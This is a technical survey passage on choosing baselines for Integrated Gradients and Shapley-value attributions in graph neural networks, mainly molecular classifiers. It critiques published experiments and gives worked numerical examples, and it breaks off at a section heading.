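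All figures are AUROCs. The networks classified held-out molecules almost perfectly. The attributions were also almost perfect for rules with a single group, but often much worse for rules with more groups. For the last rule in the table, the message-passing network classified nearly every molecule correctly, but IG ranked the atoms only slightly better than chance.

### Was the network or the attribution at fault?

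Either IG misdescribed these networks, or the networks had learned something other than the rules. To test which, McCloskey and colleagues took correctly classified molecules in which IG had highlighted the wrong atoms, and changed those atoms without changing the correct label.

One molecule had a primary amine, an ether and a phenyl group, as its rule required, and the network gave it a binding probability of 0.97. IG assigned much of the attribution to ring atoms outside these groups. McCloskey and colleagues changed those atoms and inserted a carbon between them and the amine. The new molecule still satisfied the rule, but the prediction fell to 0.20. They checked a few alterations of a few molecules and found at least one such error for every rule without a high attribution score. They concluded that the networks had not learned those rules.

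That conclusion about the networks is right, since a network that had learned the rule would not reject a molecule that satisfies it. It is harder to say what the errors show about IG. For the 2019 version, McCloskey and colleagues also tested the networks on nearly every valid molecule within two small edits of the held-out ones, a set about 5,000 times larger. For most rules, accuracy was only slightly lower there. If errors were that rare, finding them after a few attempts is some evidence that IG identified atoms the network used.

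McCloskey and colleagues ran no control, though. They do not report how many alterations left the prediction unchanged, or how often changing atoms that IG had ignored would have worked equally well. They write that they take the faithfulness of IG "as a given", and then treat the successful alterations as confirming it.

Some alterations are also hard to interpret. For a rule that involves fluoride, an unbranched alkane, a primary amine and an alcohol, changing a carbonyl's double bond to a single bond lowered the prediction from 0.97 to 0.018. This change would normally turn the carbonyl into an alcohol, one of the groups in the rule. The new alcohol may have caused the drop, rather than the loss of the carbonyl that IG had highlighted.

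Both explanations can be true, because a network can rely on a shortcut while IG misidentifies it. Matuszek and colleagues found that IG misranks atoms even in some hand-set networks that make no errors, so a low attribution score does not by itself show that the network is the cause. Splitting the pair scores equally may have lowered the results further, since an atom just outside a group gets half the credit for every pair it forms with an atom inside. Because McCloskey and colleagues used only one baseline, their results can't show how much of the problem came from using all zeros.

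Their most convincing case used molecules from a dataset for the receptor ADRB2. They labelled a molecule as binding if it had a benzene ring and a two-carbon chain ending in a charged amine. The network classified the held-out molecules perfectly, but the attributions had an AUROC of 0.11, far below chance, and consistently highlighted only the charged amine. This suggested that the rest of the pattern hardly mattered to the network. To test this, they altered one molecule so that it no longer fitted the pattern, and its score fell only from 0.999 to 0.995.

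### Blank graphs that keep their shape

Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, reused four of these labelling rules to compare attribution methods. They cite McCloskey and colleagues for their IG baseline but describe it differently, as a null graph with the same nodes and edges as the real one and the type of every atom and bond set to "unspecified". If "unspecified" has its own position in the one-hot code, its vector is not all zeros and can't coincide with a real atom type, as zero could if carbon were coded as 0.

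They too trained the networks to treat the baseline as neutral. They made null graphs from 20% of the positive examples and labelled each one positive or negative at random, with equal probability. These graphs have many different shapes, so a network has to ignore the leftover edges to predict 0.5 for all of them. Repeated copies of one null molecule would not require this. But if each null graph keeps the same random label throughout training, a network that can tell the shapes apart may memorise the labels instead of predicting 0.5.

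Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues trained 195 configurations for each combination of network type, method and task, and evaluated the most accurate tenth. IG and class activation mapping (CAM) gave the most accurate attributions overall. CAM multiplies each node's final state by the output weights, so it needs no baseline. The researchers recommend CAM where the architecture allows it and IG otherwise. But for datasets that contain structure and no informative node features, they recommend GradCAM, a relative of CAM that uses gradients. One would expect this if IG's baseline changes only the node features, but they did not test IG with another baseline.

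They also tested whether attributions follow the network when it learns the wrong rule. The labels depended on one group, P, but P appeared with a second group, Q, in a growing share of the training molecules. As that share grew, the networks got worse at recognising P alone and better at recognising the two together. Attributions from CAM and IG shifted towards both groups more consistently than those of the other methods. This supports McCloskey and colleagues' assumption about IG, at least for large shifts in what a network has learned.

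Task accuracy is still a poor predictor of attribution accuracy. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues found that attribution accuracy declined late in training even when the networks were not overfitting.

### Better evidence about what the network learned

*B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) provides a larger benchmark, with 50,000 real molecules and seven tasks. Three of the tasks are to detect boron, phosphorus or a halogen in a molecule. The others involve larger patterns or the number and size of rings.

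They checked more directly than McCloskey and colleagues whether the networks used the intended atoms. When they replaced those atoms with carbon, a GIN stopped recognising almost all the molecules that had contained boron, phosphorus or a halogen. The GIN also detected these elements, and a double-ring pattern called indole, at least 98% of the time in molecules made by combining atoms at random, which breaks most of the correlations that a shortcut would rely on. The evidence is weaker for PAINS, a collection of patterns that cause false positives in drug screening. The carbon replacement lowered the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, only from 94% to 40%, so the network probably used other atoms as well.

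In molecules that contained the pattern, IG ranked the GIN's atoms with a mean AUROC of 0.85. The score was 0.69 for PAINS and 0.67 for rings of more than six atoms. Ring tasks are difficult for any baseline that changes only the features, because blank atoms in a ring still form a ring. A network that recognises rings from the edges alone could give the same output for the baseline as for the real molecule, and IG's attributions would then sum to zero. But most of the other methods also did poorly on large rings, and the GIN learned that task less well than most, so the low score is not specific evidence against the baseline.

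Attributions can also be poor when atoms are removed outright. Proszewska and colleagues computed exact Shapley values for the GIN on small molecules, deleting absent atoms together with their bonds. The results were nearly perfect for simple patterns but much worse for PAINS and large rings, with an AUROC as low as 0.10 for some PAINS molecules. The method used no feature baseline and had no sampling error, so either the GIN did not rely on the annotated atoms in the expected way or its outputs for fragments were misleading.

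### When the answer needs no evidence

A labelling rule specifies which atoms determine the label, but the network may predict the label in some other way. It may use a correlated group, as in the experiment with P and Q, or only one of two copies of a group. Less obviously, it may use no atoms at all for one of the classes. To find boron, for instance, a network can output "no" by default and switch to "yes" when it detects a boron atom. The "no" then comes from a bias term, and no atom in a boron-free molecule is evidence for it.

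AUROC is undefined for molecules without a relevant pattern, because they have no correct atoms to rank. For these molecules, Proszewska and colleagues instead test whether any atom's score is an outlier among the scores in its molecule. IG passed for only 39% of them when averaged over the tasks, and for only 7% in the PAINS task. In the boron task, 98% of all molecules lack a relevant pattern. The benchmark reports only one version of IG, so these figures don't separate the effect of the baseline from other causes.

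A constructed example shows how a trained null molecule can make this worse. Let $m$ be 1 if a molecule contains boron and 0 if not, and let the network's probability of "yes" be $\sigma(10m-5)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The probability is 0.993 with boron and 0.007 without. The zero baseline contains no boron, so its output is also 0.007. For a molecule of ten carbons, the attributions are all zero, which is correct because the network's output is its default.

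Now suppose that training forces the blank molecule to 0.5. The network has to distinguish a blank molecule from a real one without boron, for example by computing

$$\sigma(10m-5s),\qquad s=\min(1,\text{sum of all atom-type entries}).$$

Any real molecule has $s=1$, so the predictions for real molecules don't change. But the attributions for the ten carbons must now add up to $0.007-0.5=-0.493$, or about −0.049 each. Every carbon appears to be evidence against boron, although its presence only shows that the molecule isn't blank.

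Equal scores would pass the outlier test. But if the network computes $s$ from carbon atoms only, a molecule with eight carbons and two oxygens gets −0.062 for each carbon and 0 for each oxygen, and the test flags the oxygens as outliers. The network still predicts these molecules correctly, and its baseline output is 0.5, as McCloskey and colleagues recommend.

If one class is the default, a baseline that produces the default answer can be more informative than a neutral one. For a molecule of nine carbons and one boron, the original network gives the boron an attribution of 0.987 and the carbons 0, while the retrained network gives the boron 1.04 and each carbon −0.06. The boron ranks first in both cases, so AUROC does not reveal the difference. Under the labelling rules, a molecule that contains none of the groups fails "fluoride and carbonyl" and satisfies "no primary amine". Labelling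 half the null molecules 1 and half 0 overrides both rules.

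## Experiments that replace zero with other feature values

McCloskey and colleagues kept the zero baseline and trained their networks to treat it as neutral. Another option is to change the baseline values without changing the network. A replacement atom might have the average features of the molecule, a 1 in every position, random numbers, or the features of a real atom from the data. Each choice compares the molecule with a different reference, so the resulting attributions measure different things about the same prediction.

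### What researchers found with images

Photographs came first, because there the effect of a baseline is visible. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) looked for alternatives to the black baseline, with which IG gives black pixels no credit. They tried several replacements:

- The valid image farthest from the input changes every pixel, so it has no such blind spot. But it contains a lot of information about the input and is a poor stand-in for missing information.
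- A blurred copy removes detail in a way people find natural. Pixels that resemble their neighbours hardly change, however, so IG favours edges and fine texture.
- Random noise can match the input at some pixels by chance. Averaging the attributions over many random images removes these accidents.

Sturmfels and colleagues also tested the baselines on 1,000 correctly classified images by removing the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how far the output fell. Uniform noise and real training images did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, so the result depended partly on how the test represented a missing pixel. They did not name a best baseline.

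Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give more recent figures on how large the effect can be. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, they used a score called DiffID to compare three methods on 500 ImageNet photographs. DiffID is the model's confidence as one adds pixels in order of attribution, minus its confidence as one removes them in that order. A higher score is better.

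| Method | Zero (black) | Mean colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Replacing the all-zero (black) baseline with a blurred copy of the image nearly doubles IG's score. But zero is the best of the three baselines for Spectral IG, which adds the broad shapes of an image before its fine detail, and the mean is best for Guided IG. How well a baseline works therefore depends on the path from it to the input.

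The results also depend on the measure. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compared twelve baselines. A score based on deleting pixels changed by less than 0.001 between zero, a random colour and the mean colour, but for one of the two models, a measure of instability rose from 1.07 with zero to 89.6 with a random colour.

### What each replacement does to an atom

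The two oxygen-counting networks from earlier provide an example with one-hot atom types. The first sums the oxygen column, and the second adds 1 for every atom and subtracts the sum of the carbon column. Both output 1 for ethanol. The table shows the IG scores for each of ethanol's two carbons and its oxygen.

| Baseline atom (carbon, oxygen) | First network: each carbon, oxygen | Second network: each carbon, oxygen |
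|---|---|---|
| Zero (0, 0) | 0, 1 | −1, 0 |
| All ones (1, 1) | −1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Mean of ethanol (0.67, 0.33) | −0.33, 0.67 | −0.33, 0.67 |
| Mean of a dataset (0.7, 0.3) | −0.3, 0.7 | −0.3, 0.7 |

The entries of this mean atom add up to 1, as a real atom's do, although no real atom is two thirds carbon and one third oxygen. The same is true at every point on the line between the mean atom and a real one. The two networks give the same outputs for all such inputs, so they get the same scores, which is an advantage over the zero baseline. The oxygen's carbon entry also changes now, from 0.67 to 0, so IG can attribute part of the prediction to the atom not being carbon.

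The disadvantage is that the mean of a molecule preserves its composition. Three mean atoms contain two carbons and one oxygen, just like ethanol. A network that only counts oxygens outputs 1 for both ethanol and this baseline, so the scores add up to zero. They rank the oxygen first, but they don't explain why the output is 1 instead of 0. With the dataset mean as the baseline, the scores account for ethanol having more oxygen than a typical molecule of its size. Three such mean atoms contain 0.9 oxygens, so the scores add up to 0.1.

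A baseline that gives every atom the mean features works worst when all atoms are alike. In a ring of six carbons whose only features are atom types, the mean atom is a carbon, so the baseline is identical to the input. Every attribution is then zero, whatever the network has learned about rings.

An all-ones atom belongs to every type at once. In the table, using it as the baseline swaps the two networks' zero-baseline scores, so it is no more neutral than zero. It is also a more extreme input when there are many types. With a one-hot code for 14 types, its entries add up to 14, compared with 1 for a real atom and 0 for a blank one.

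Random noise can preserve the general statistics of the data while destroying any pattern. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) used it this way for recordings of brain activity, alongside a zero baseline that represented no signal. The noise had the mean and variance of the training data, so its values were realistic, but it had no organised pattern over time, and comparing against it therefore tests what the pattern contributes.

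That is less natural for atom types, where noise can produce half an oxygen or a negative amount of carbon. It can also give different scores to atoms that are identical in every respect. In the path network from earlier, with all features at 1, IG multiplies the change in a feature by 5 at each end of the path. If the random baseline values at the two ends are 0.2 and −0.1, the scores are 4 and 5.5. Averaging over many draws removes the difference. (The next section covers a comparison by Simpson and colleagues of zero, uniform and Gaussian baselines on citation graphs.)

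### Averaging over real inputs

Expected Gradients, which Erion and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, uses real inputs as baselines. It draws them from a set of data $D$, runs IG from each, and averages the attributions:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x,x')\big].$$

Completeness means that these scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output over $D$. In practice, you draw a new baseline and a new position on the line for each sample. Erion and colleagues found that the attributions on a synthetic dataset settled after 100 to 200 baselines.

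*Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) lists a single average of training inputs among the common baselines. Using this average can give a different result from averaging the attributions over many baselines when the network is not linear. Suppose a unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_{\text{O}}-1)$, where $x_{\text{O}}$ is an atom's oxygen entry. The unit gives 1 for an oxygen and 0 for a carbon. In a dataset with 70% carbon and 30% oxygen, the average atom has an oxygen entry of 0.3, for which the unit gives 0, so IG attributes 1 to a real oxygen. With Expected Gradients, 70% of the baselines are carbons, which give an attribution of 1, and 30% are oxygens, which give 0, so the average attribution is 0.7.

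The choice of $D$ determines what the attributions explain. *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (2024) makes this point for particle physics, where a network has to separate rare collisions involving new particles from a background of ordinary ones. Drawing the baselines from the background shows how the network tells the two apart. Similarly, to explain why a network classifies a molecule as toxic, one could draw baselines from non-toxic molecules.

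Taking replacement values from another example is harder for molecules than for photographs of equal size. Each pixel has a counterpart in the other photograph, but the three atoms of ethanol have no natural counterparts in a molecule of twenty atoms. The simplest solution is to sample individual atoms from other molecules and put their features into the existing positions, leaving the bonds unchanged. The features then all come from real atoms, but the resulting molecule can be chemically impossible, for example when a fluorine replaces a carbon that has four bonds.

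*GraphSVX* (Duval and Malliaros, 2021) presents a Shapley method for graph networks and mentions both random and expected feature values as ways to cancel a node's influence. To neutralise a single feature, the method sets it to its expected value in the dataset. This avoids the matching problem but produces the fractional atoms described above if the features are one-hot.

### Why GraphSHAP-IQ uses the mean

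Muschalik and colleagues developed GraphSHAP-IQ to compute exact Shapley values for graph neural networks, along with the joint contributions of groups of nodes. It replaces an absent node's features with the mean node features of the graph and keeps the node's edges. Computing exact values normally requires running the network once for every subset of nodes, which is about a billion runs for a molecule of 30 atoms. GraphSHAP-IQ needed 7,693 runs for one such molecule.

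In a message-passing network, a node's state after $\ell$ layers depends only on nodes within $\ell$ edges, so masking a more distant node cannot change that state. If the readout and the output layer are linear, the algorithm therefore only has to try subsets that fit inside the $\ell$-edge neighbourhood of a single node.

Muschalik and colleagues mask nodes instead of deleting them because, they claim, networks perform poorly on fragments. They cite earlier work for this claim and do not test it on their own networks. The worry is reasonable, but a whole molecule in which some atoms are two thirds carbon is also unlike anything in the training data. Without a test, it is unclear which input misleads the network more. Muschalik and colleagues do acknowledge that cut-out subgraphs, edge removal or learned masks might reveal other properties of a network.

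Keeping the edges also has a practical benefit, at least for a GCN. Deleting a node lowers its neighbours' degrees, which changes the weights of their messages. The deletion can therefore affect a state $\ell+1$ edges away after only $\ell$ layers, so the neighbourhoods that GraphSHAP-IQ searches would be too small.

One of their examples shows how a mean baseline can influence an explanation. A network correctly predicted that pyridine has no benzene ring, and the Shapley values highlighted the nitrogen that replaces one of benzene's six carbons, which makes chemical sense. But if we count only the ring atoms, the mean atom is five sixths carbon and one sixth nitrogen. Restoring a carbon therefore changes the carbon and nitrogen entries by 1/6 each, while restoring the nitrogen changes them by 5/6 each. Because a mean baseline changes the features of rare atoms more, the example would be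 more convincing if the nitrogen also stood out with another baseline.

A method with a similar name, *GRAPHSHAP* (2022), avoids replacement values. It explains classifiers whose graphs all have the same set of nodes by scoring small patterns of edges. It masks a pattern by deleting its edges, which is possible because the classifier accepts any graph on those nodes. A second version also adds any edges of the pattern that are missing, so that their absence can count as evidence.

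### The edges remain, and may matter more

None of the feature replacements removes an edge. A nonzero replacement can even increase the effect of the edges on the baseline output. Suppose every node in the path-and-triangle network has the baseline value $c$. The outputs are then

$$f_{\text{path}} = 7+17c, \qquad f_{\text{triangle}} = 9+27c .$$

The triangle's extra edge raises the baseline output by 2 when $c=0$, by 7 when $c=0.5$ and by 12 when $c=1$. When the actual features are all 1, the node scores on the path are $5(1-c)$, $7(1-c)$ and $5(1-c)$. As $c$ approaches 1, the scores shrink and the baseline output, which the scores leave out, includes more of the edges' effect. The mean baseline is $c=1$ because all the nodes have the same feature value, so it gives every node a score of zero even though the network's output for the path is 24.

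If we remove the bias from the first layer, the baseline outputs become $17c$ and $27c$, which are equal only when $c$ is zero. The same applies to the main networks with hand-set weights that Matuszek and colleagues built, in which a blank atom sends no messages and is equivalent to an absent one. A mean atom has positive entries and can send messages, so masking with the mean would no longer be equivalent to removing the atom. Zero is therefore better for silencing the edges in networks like these, although the mean is better for making sense of one-hot codes.

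### The TN-SHAP-G tests

Two experiments in *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) seem to address the choice of baseline directly. The paper's method approximates Shapley values for large graphs. It masks sampled subsets of nodes, records the network's outputs, and fits a simpler function to them. This function has one small table of numbers for each node, and the tables are linked as the nodes are. The function's Shapley values are quick to compute.

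The first experiment used Mutagenicity, a dataset of 4,337 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. For each of three baselines, Heidari and Rabusseau took 30 molecules with at most 20 atoms and also computed the exact values by trying every subset. They compared the two sets of scores using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the sets are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Baseline | Match with exact atom scores | Match with exact scores for pairs of atoms | Standard deviation of the output across subsets |
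|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the molecule | 0.997 | 0.868 | 0.20 |
| Zero | 0.976 | 0.878 | 0.24 |
| All ones | 0.998 | 0.719 | 6.45 |

The paper concludes that the atom scores are "robust to the choice of baseline", but the experiment shows this only for the accuracy of the approximation. The exact values in each row use the same baseline as the approximate ones, so a perfect approximation would score 1 in all three rows even if the baselines gave completely different explanations.

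The first oxygen-counting network shows how much the exact scores can differ between baselines. For ethanol's two carbons and oxygen, they are (0, 0, 1) with a zero baseline and (−1, −1, 0) with an all-ones baseline, which gives a cosine similarity of 0. The similarity between the zero-baseline and mean-baseline scores is 0.82. A method that computed all these scores exactly would still pass the test perfectly.

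The last column of the table shows that masking with all-ones atoms makes the output vary about 30 times as much as masking with zeros or the mean. The scores under that baseline probably reflect the effect of moving away from an extreme input more than the chemistry of the molecule. Zeros and the mean give similar spreads, but their outputs may still differ on individual subsets.

Cosine similarity can also be high for scores that rank atoms differently, if all the scores in a molecule share a large common component. The scores (10, 10, 11) and (10, 11, 10) have a similarity of 0.997, although the highest score falls on a different atom in each. In a further test on synthetic graphs with continuous features, Heidari and Rabusseau report similarities of 0.994 for feature masking and 0.993 for node removal. A stricter measure, the share of variance in the exact scores that the approximation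 captures, was 0.980 for masking and only 0.860 for removal.

The second experiment on Mutagenicity compared masking atoms with the mean and removing them, on 15 molecules of at most 14 atoms.

| Absent atoms | Match with exact atom scores | Match with exact scores for pairs of atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Masked with the mean | 0.9999 | 0.991 |
| Removed | 0.989 | 0.886 |

Removal was harder to approximate even though Heidari and Rabusseau allowed the fitted function larger tables for it. They explain that removing atoms changes the routes along which messages travel, so the output varies less smoothly from one subset to the next. This fits the view that masking holds part of the structure's effect fixed. But they again compared each approximation only with exact values of its own kind. They do not report a comparison between the two sets of exact values, although they had both for the same 15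 molecules and would not have needed to run the network again.

On the three-node path, deleting absent nodes gives exact Shapley values of 6.67, 10.67 and 6.67, which add up to the full output of 24. Masking with zeros gives 5, 7 and 5, and masking with the mean gives 0 for every node. Zero masking is much closer to removal than mean masking is, with a similarity of 0.998, although its scores add up to only 17. A trained molecular network could behave differently.

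### Agreement between baselines

A controlled comparison would compute the scores for one trained network and one set of molecules under several baselines, then compare the rankings. No published study appears to have done this for feature baselines on graphs.

Researchers have measured agreement between attributions on graphs in other ways. Chemistry software can turn different text descriptions of the same molecule into different graphs. *Aligning Molecular Graph Explanations with Chemical Identity via InChIfied Invariants* (2026) compares IG scores for 10,000 pairs of such graphs using Kendall's tau, which depends on how many pairs of atoms two rankings put in the same order. *Fragment-Level Graph Encoding for Interpretable Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) measures how well rankings from IG agree with those from GNNExplainer, a method that learns which nodes and edges to mask. Sahoo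 and Mishra measure how much the most important features overlap between random seeds and between architectures. The last two studies use a zero baseline for IG, but any of these measures would work for comparing two baselines.

Heidari and Rabusseau prove that if two ways of assigning outputs to subsets never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, the resulting Shapley values differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ for every node. They use this to bound the error of their approximation, but it also applies to comparing two baselines. If mean atoms and blank atoms led to nearly the same output for every subset, their scores would also be nearly the same. All-ones atoms are unlikely to meet this condition, because the output varies much more with them.

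*Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that each set of scores can be valid for its own baseline, so disagreement between them would not mean that either was wrong. Agreement would mean that the choice among feature values makes little practical difference for that network, but it would not show what the edges contribute, since all of these baselines keep the same edges.

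## Baselines built from the graph or learned from the model

The baselines described so far put chosen values into every node. Simpson and colleagues instead take the baseline from the graph, by comparing the node they want to explain with a distant node. GraphMask, an older method, learns a replacement for each message it drops.

### A distant node as the baseline

Simpson and colleagues call their method graph-based IG. It explains a prediction about a single node $x$. The baseline is another node $b$, as far from $x$ as possible, and the method adds up gradients along the shortest paths between them:

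$$\mathrm{GB\text{-}IG}_j(b,x)=\sum_{\gamma\in\Gamma}\frac{1}{|\gamma|}\sum_{i=1}^{|\gamma|}\big[X(\gamma_{i+1})-X(\gamma_i)\big]_j\,\frac{\partial F(X(\gamma_i),A)}{\partial x_j}.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the set of shortest paths from $b$ to $x$, $|\gamma|$ is the number of edges on path $\gamma$, and $X(\gamma_i)$ holds the features of its $i$-th node. Each step multiplies the change in feature $j$ from one node to the next by the gradient at the earlier node.

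Several nodes can be equally far from $x$. In a star, for example, every outer node is one edge from the centre. To avoid computing scores for all of them, Simpson and colleagues choose one using the degrees of the nodes on its paths:

$$p(\gamma)=\prod_i\frac{1}{\deg(\gamma_i)},\qquad I(\gamma)=\sum_i\log_2\deg(\gamma_i),\qquad E=\sum_{\gamma\in\Gamma}p(\gamma)\,I(\gamma).$$

They call $I$ the information of a path and $E$ the entropy of the set of paths, and they pick the node with the largest $E$. They reason that paths through well-connected nodes carry the most information.

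The rule usually does the opposite. Suppose two candidate nodes each have one shortest path to $x$, and the degrees multiply to 8 on the first path and 32 on the second. The first path gives $I=3$ and $E=3/8\approx0.38$, while the second gives $I=5$ but $E=5/32\approx0.16$. The rule picks the less connected path because $p$ shrinks faster than $I$ grows. However, having more shortest paths does raise $E$.

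### A path worked by hand

Take a path of three nodes, A–B–C, with feature values 0, 2 and 1, and explain C. The farthest node is A. For the network, we can use the earlier two-layer example with a bias of 1, but read the output only at C:

$$F = 2+x_A+2x_B+2x_C = 8.$$

The notation leaves unclear where the features of a node on the path enter the network. This example assumes they temporarily replace C's own features, because the completeness argument makes most sense that way. C's value goes from 0 to 2 to 1, and the output goes from 6 to 10 to 8. The gradient with respect to C's feature is always 2, so the first step contributes $2\times(2-0)=4$ and the second $2\times(1-2)=-2$. The sum is 2, which equals the change in output, $8-6$. Dividing the sum by the two edges gives a score of 1.

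When a network is linear in its features, the sum over a path depends only on the path's first and last nodes, so passing through B does not change it.

In a nonlinear network the nodes in between matter, but the steps may be too large. The earlier function $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ is flat above 1. Along the same values 0, 2 and 1, the first step contributes $1\times2=2$ and the second contributes 0. The sum is 2, although the output rises only from 0 to 1. Ordinary IG avoids this error by taking many small steps, whereas graph-based IG takes one step per edge.

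Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method lacks ordinary completeness. They instead prove path-wise completeness, in which the scores add up to $F(x)-F(b)$ once for every shortest path, so two shortest paths double the total. The proof also treats the coarse steps as an exact integral and omits the factor $1/|\gamma|$, which halved the score in the example. An analyst therefore can't check an implementation by comparing the sum of the scores with the change in output.

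The method uses the edges to determine which features to try and in what order, but it keeps the matrix $A$ fixed and never evaluates the network on a graph with different edges. This is a limitation for a method meant to capture structure.

### Graph-based IG against three ordinary baselines

Simpson and colleagues trained a three-layer GCN on four synthetic datasets and three citation networks. They made the synthetic graphs with ShapeGGen, a generator that Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*. ShapeGGen builds graphs around a motif, here a "house" or a circle, so the nodes that should matter are known. Similar nodes tend to be connected in two of the synthetic datasets (homophily +1), and dissimilar nodes tend to be connected in the other two (−1).

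Fidelity here is the average drop in the prediction after setting the selected nodes' features to zero. The Jaccard index is the number of nodes that the explanation and the motif share, divided by the number in at least one of them.

| Dataset | Fidelity: IG zero | IG uniform | IG Gaussian | Graph-based IG | Jaccard: IG zero | IG uniform | IG Gaussian | Graph-based IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
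| House, +1 | −0.055 | 0.021 | 0.014 | 0.023 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.105 |
| House, −1 | −0.040 | 0.027 | 0.034 | 0.056 | 0.005 | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.105 |
| Circle, +1 | −0.038 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.042 | 0.006 | 0.059 | 0.000 | 0.215 |
| Circle, −1 | −0.177 | −0.061 | −0.025 | 0.011 | 0.016 | 0.061 | 0.000 | 0.229 |

Graph-based IG performs best in every row on both measures. With a zero baseline, IG selected nodes whose removal made the network more confident, and it almost entirely missed the motif. IG with a uniform random baseline also missed most of the motif, so the failure is not specific to the zero baseline.

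The overlap is still small. If the motif and the explanation each have five nodes, sharing one node gives a Jaccard index of 1/9, or about 0.11, and sharing two gives 0.25. Some of this overlap may arise simply because every path used by graph-based IG ends at the node being explained, which belongs to the motif in the paper's illustrations. Simpson and colleagues didn't test random scores for nodes on the path, or ordinary IG along a straight line from the same distant node's features. Either control would help show whether the paths themselves improve the explanation.

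On the citation networks, IG had negative fidelity with both the zero and the uniform baseline. Graph-based IG scored 0.018 on PubMed and 0.013 on CiteSeer, compared with 0.003 and 0.004 for the Gaussian baseline. On Cora, the Gaussian baseline scored slightly higher, at 0.0079 compared with 0.0067 for graph-based IG.

The Gaussian baseline is an odd winner because it is the input plus random noise. The factor $x_i-x'_i$ in IG is therefore the noise with its sign reversed, so each feature's score has a random sign. If such scores can come out ahead, differences of this size probably mean little, and the published tables include no measure of spread. Graph-based IG also selected more nodes than Gaussian IG, about 22% against 7% on PubMed and 18% against 9% on Cora. Blanking more nodes gives the prediction more opportunity to fall.

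### What the threshold and the fidelity test assume

Simpson and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and used a threshold of 0.8 to decide which nodes count as important. They cite Agarwal and colleagues for this number, but Agarwal and colleagues describe keeping the top 25% of nodes, features or edges. Simpson and colleagues leave choosing a suitable threshold to future work.

The rescaling alone could produce negative fidelity. Suppose three nodes have scores of −5, −4 and −1. If the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, the rescaled scores are 0, 0.25 and 1, and the threshold selects the third node. But that node's original score is negative, so blanking it may well raise the prediction. The results don't show how often this happened.

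The fidelity test also changes only features, so a high score shows that the features of the selected nodes matter but is not evidence that the method has found important edges. One can give a trained GCN a different adjacency matrix, as Di Mauro and colleagues did when they compared edge deletion with message suppression. Simpson and colleagues, however, say that a GCN's structure "cannot be changed" because the GCN is transductive, meaning that it trains on the same graph for which it makes predictions.

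### GraphMask's learned messages

Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking*, introduced GraphMask to find edges that a trained network can do without. It puts a gate $z$ on every message in every layer $k$:

$$\tilde m_{uv}^{(k)} = z_{uv}^{(k)}\,m_{uv}^{(k)}+\big(1-z_{uv}^{(k)}\big)\,b^{(k)} .$$

GraphMask learns a vector $b^{(k)}$ for each layer and replaces a message with it when the gate is closed ($z=0$). Message suppression is the special case where $b^{(k)}=0$.

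The baseline $b$ is learned because a network can depend on how many messages a node usually receives. Suppose a node sums ten messages, each close to 1, and only two matter. Setting the other eight to 0 reduces the sum from about 10 to about 2, a value the later layers may never have received in training. Setting each of them to 1 instead keeps the sum near 10.

A small neural network sets each gate from the message and the states of the nodes at both ends. Schlichtkrull and colleagues train it, together with the vectors $b$, while keeping the original network fixed. In words, the objective is

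$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\;\min_{\pi,\,b}\;\sum_{G}\Big(\text{number of open gates}+\lambda\big(D[f(G)\,\|\,f(G_S)]-\beta\big)\Big).$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the parameters of the gate network, $G_S$ is the graph after masking, and $D$ measures how far the masked output is from the original. The tolerance $\beta$ was 0.03. During training, $\lambda$ rises when $D$ exceeds $\beta$, which forces gates to reopen, and falls when $D$ is below $\beta$, which lets more gates close. Because the number of open gates has no useful gradient, training samples the gates from a distribution that often gives exactly 0 or 1 but also allows values in between.

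### Counting coloured edges

Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested GraphMask on a task where the correct explanation is known. Each graph is a star with 6 to 12 outer nodes and coloured edges, and the network has to predict whether the graph has more edges of colour $x$ than of colour $y$. A one-layer network learned to do this perfectly. It must count both colours, so the correct explanation is exactly the edges of those two colours.

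| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphMask | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| IG on edges, zero baseline | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask with gates fitted to each graph | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |

Fitting the gates separately for each graph fails because the method can use the prediction it is supposed to explain. If the prediction is yes, a single edge of colour $x$ is enough to reproduce it, so all the other gates can close. Schlichtkrull and colleagues call this hindsight bias and avoid it by training one gate network on many graphs without giving it access to the prediction.

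IG did fairly well. Its errors came largely from the need for a single threshold, since the size of its scores varied with the number of edges. The test also provides little evidence for choosing between zero and a learned vector. Schlichtkrull and colleagues point out that a network that solves the task has to cope with changes in degree, because the number of edges varied in training. This makes suppression unusually safe here. They did not report a version of GraphMask with $b$ fixed at zero.

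### Why partly open gates understate long routes

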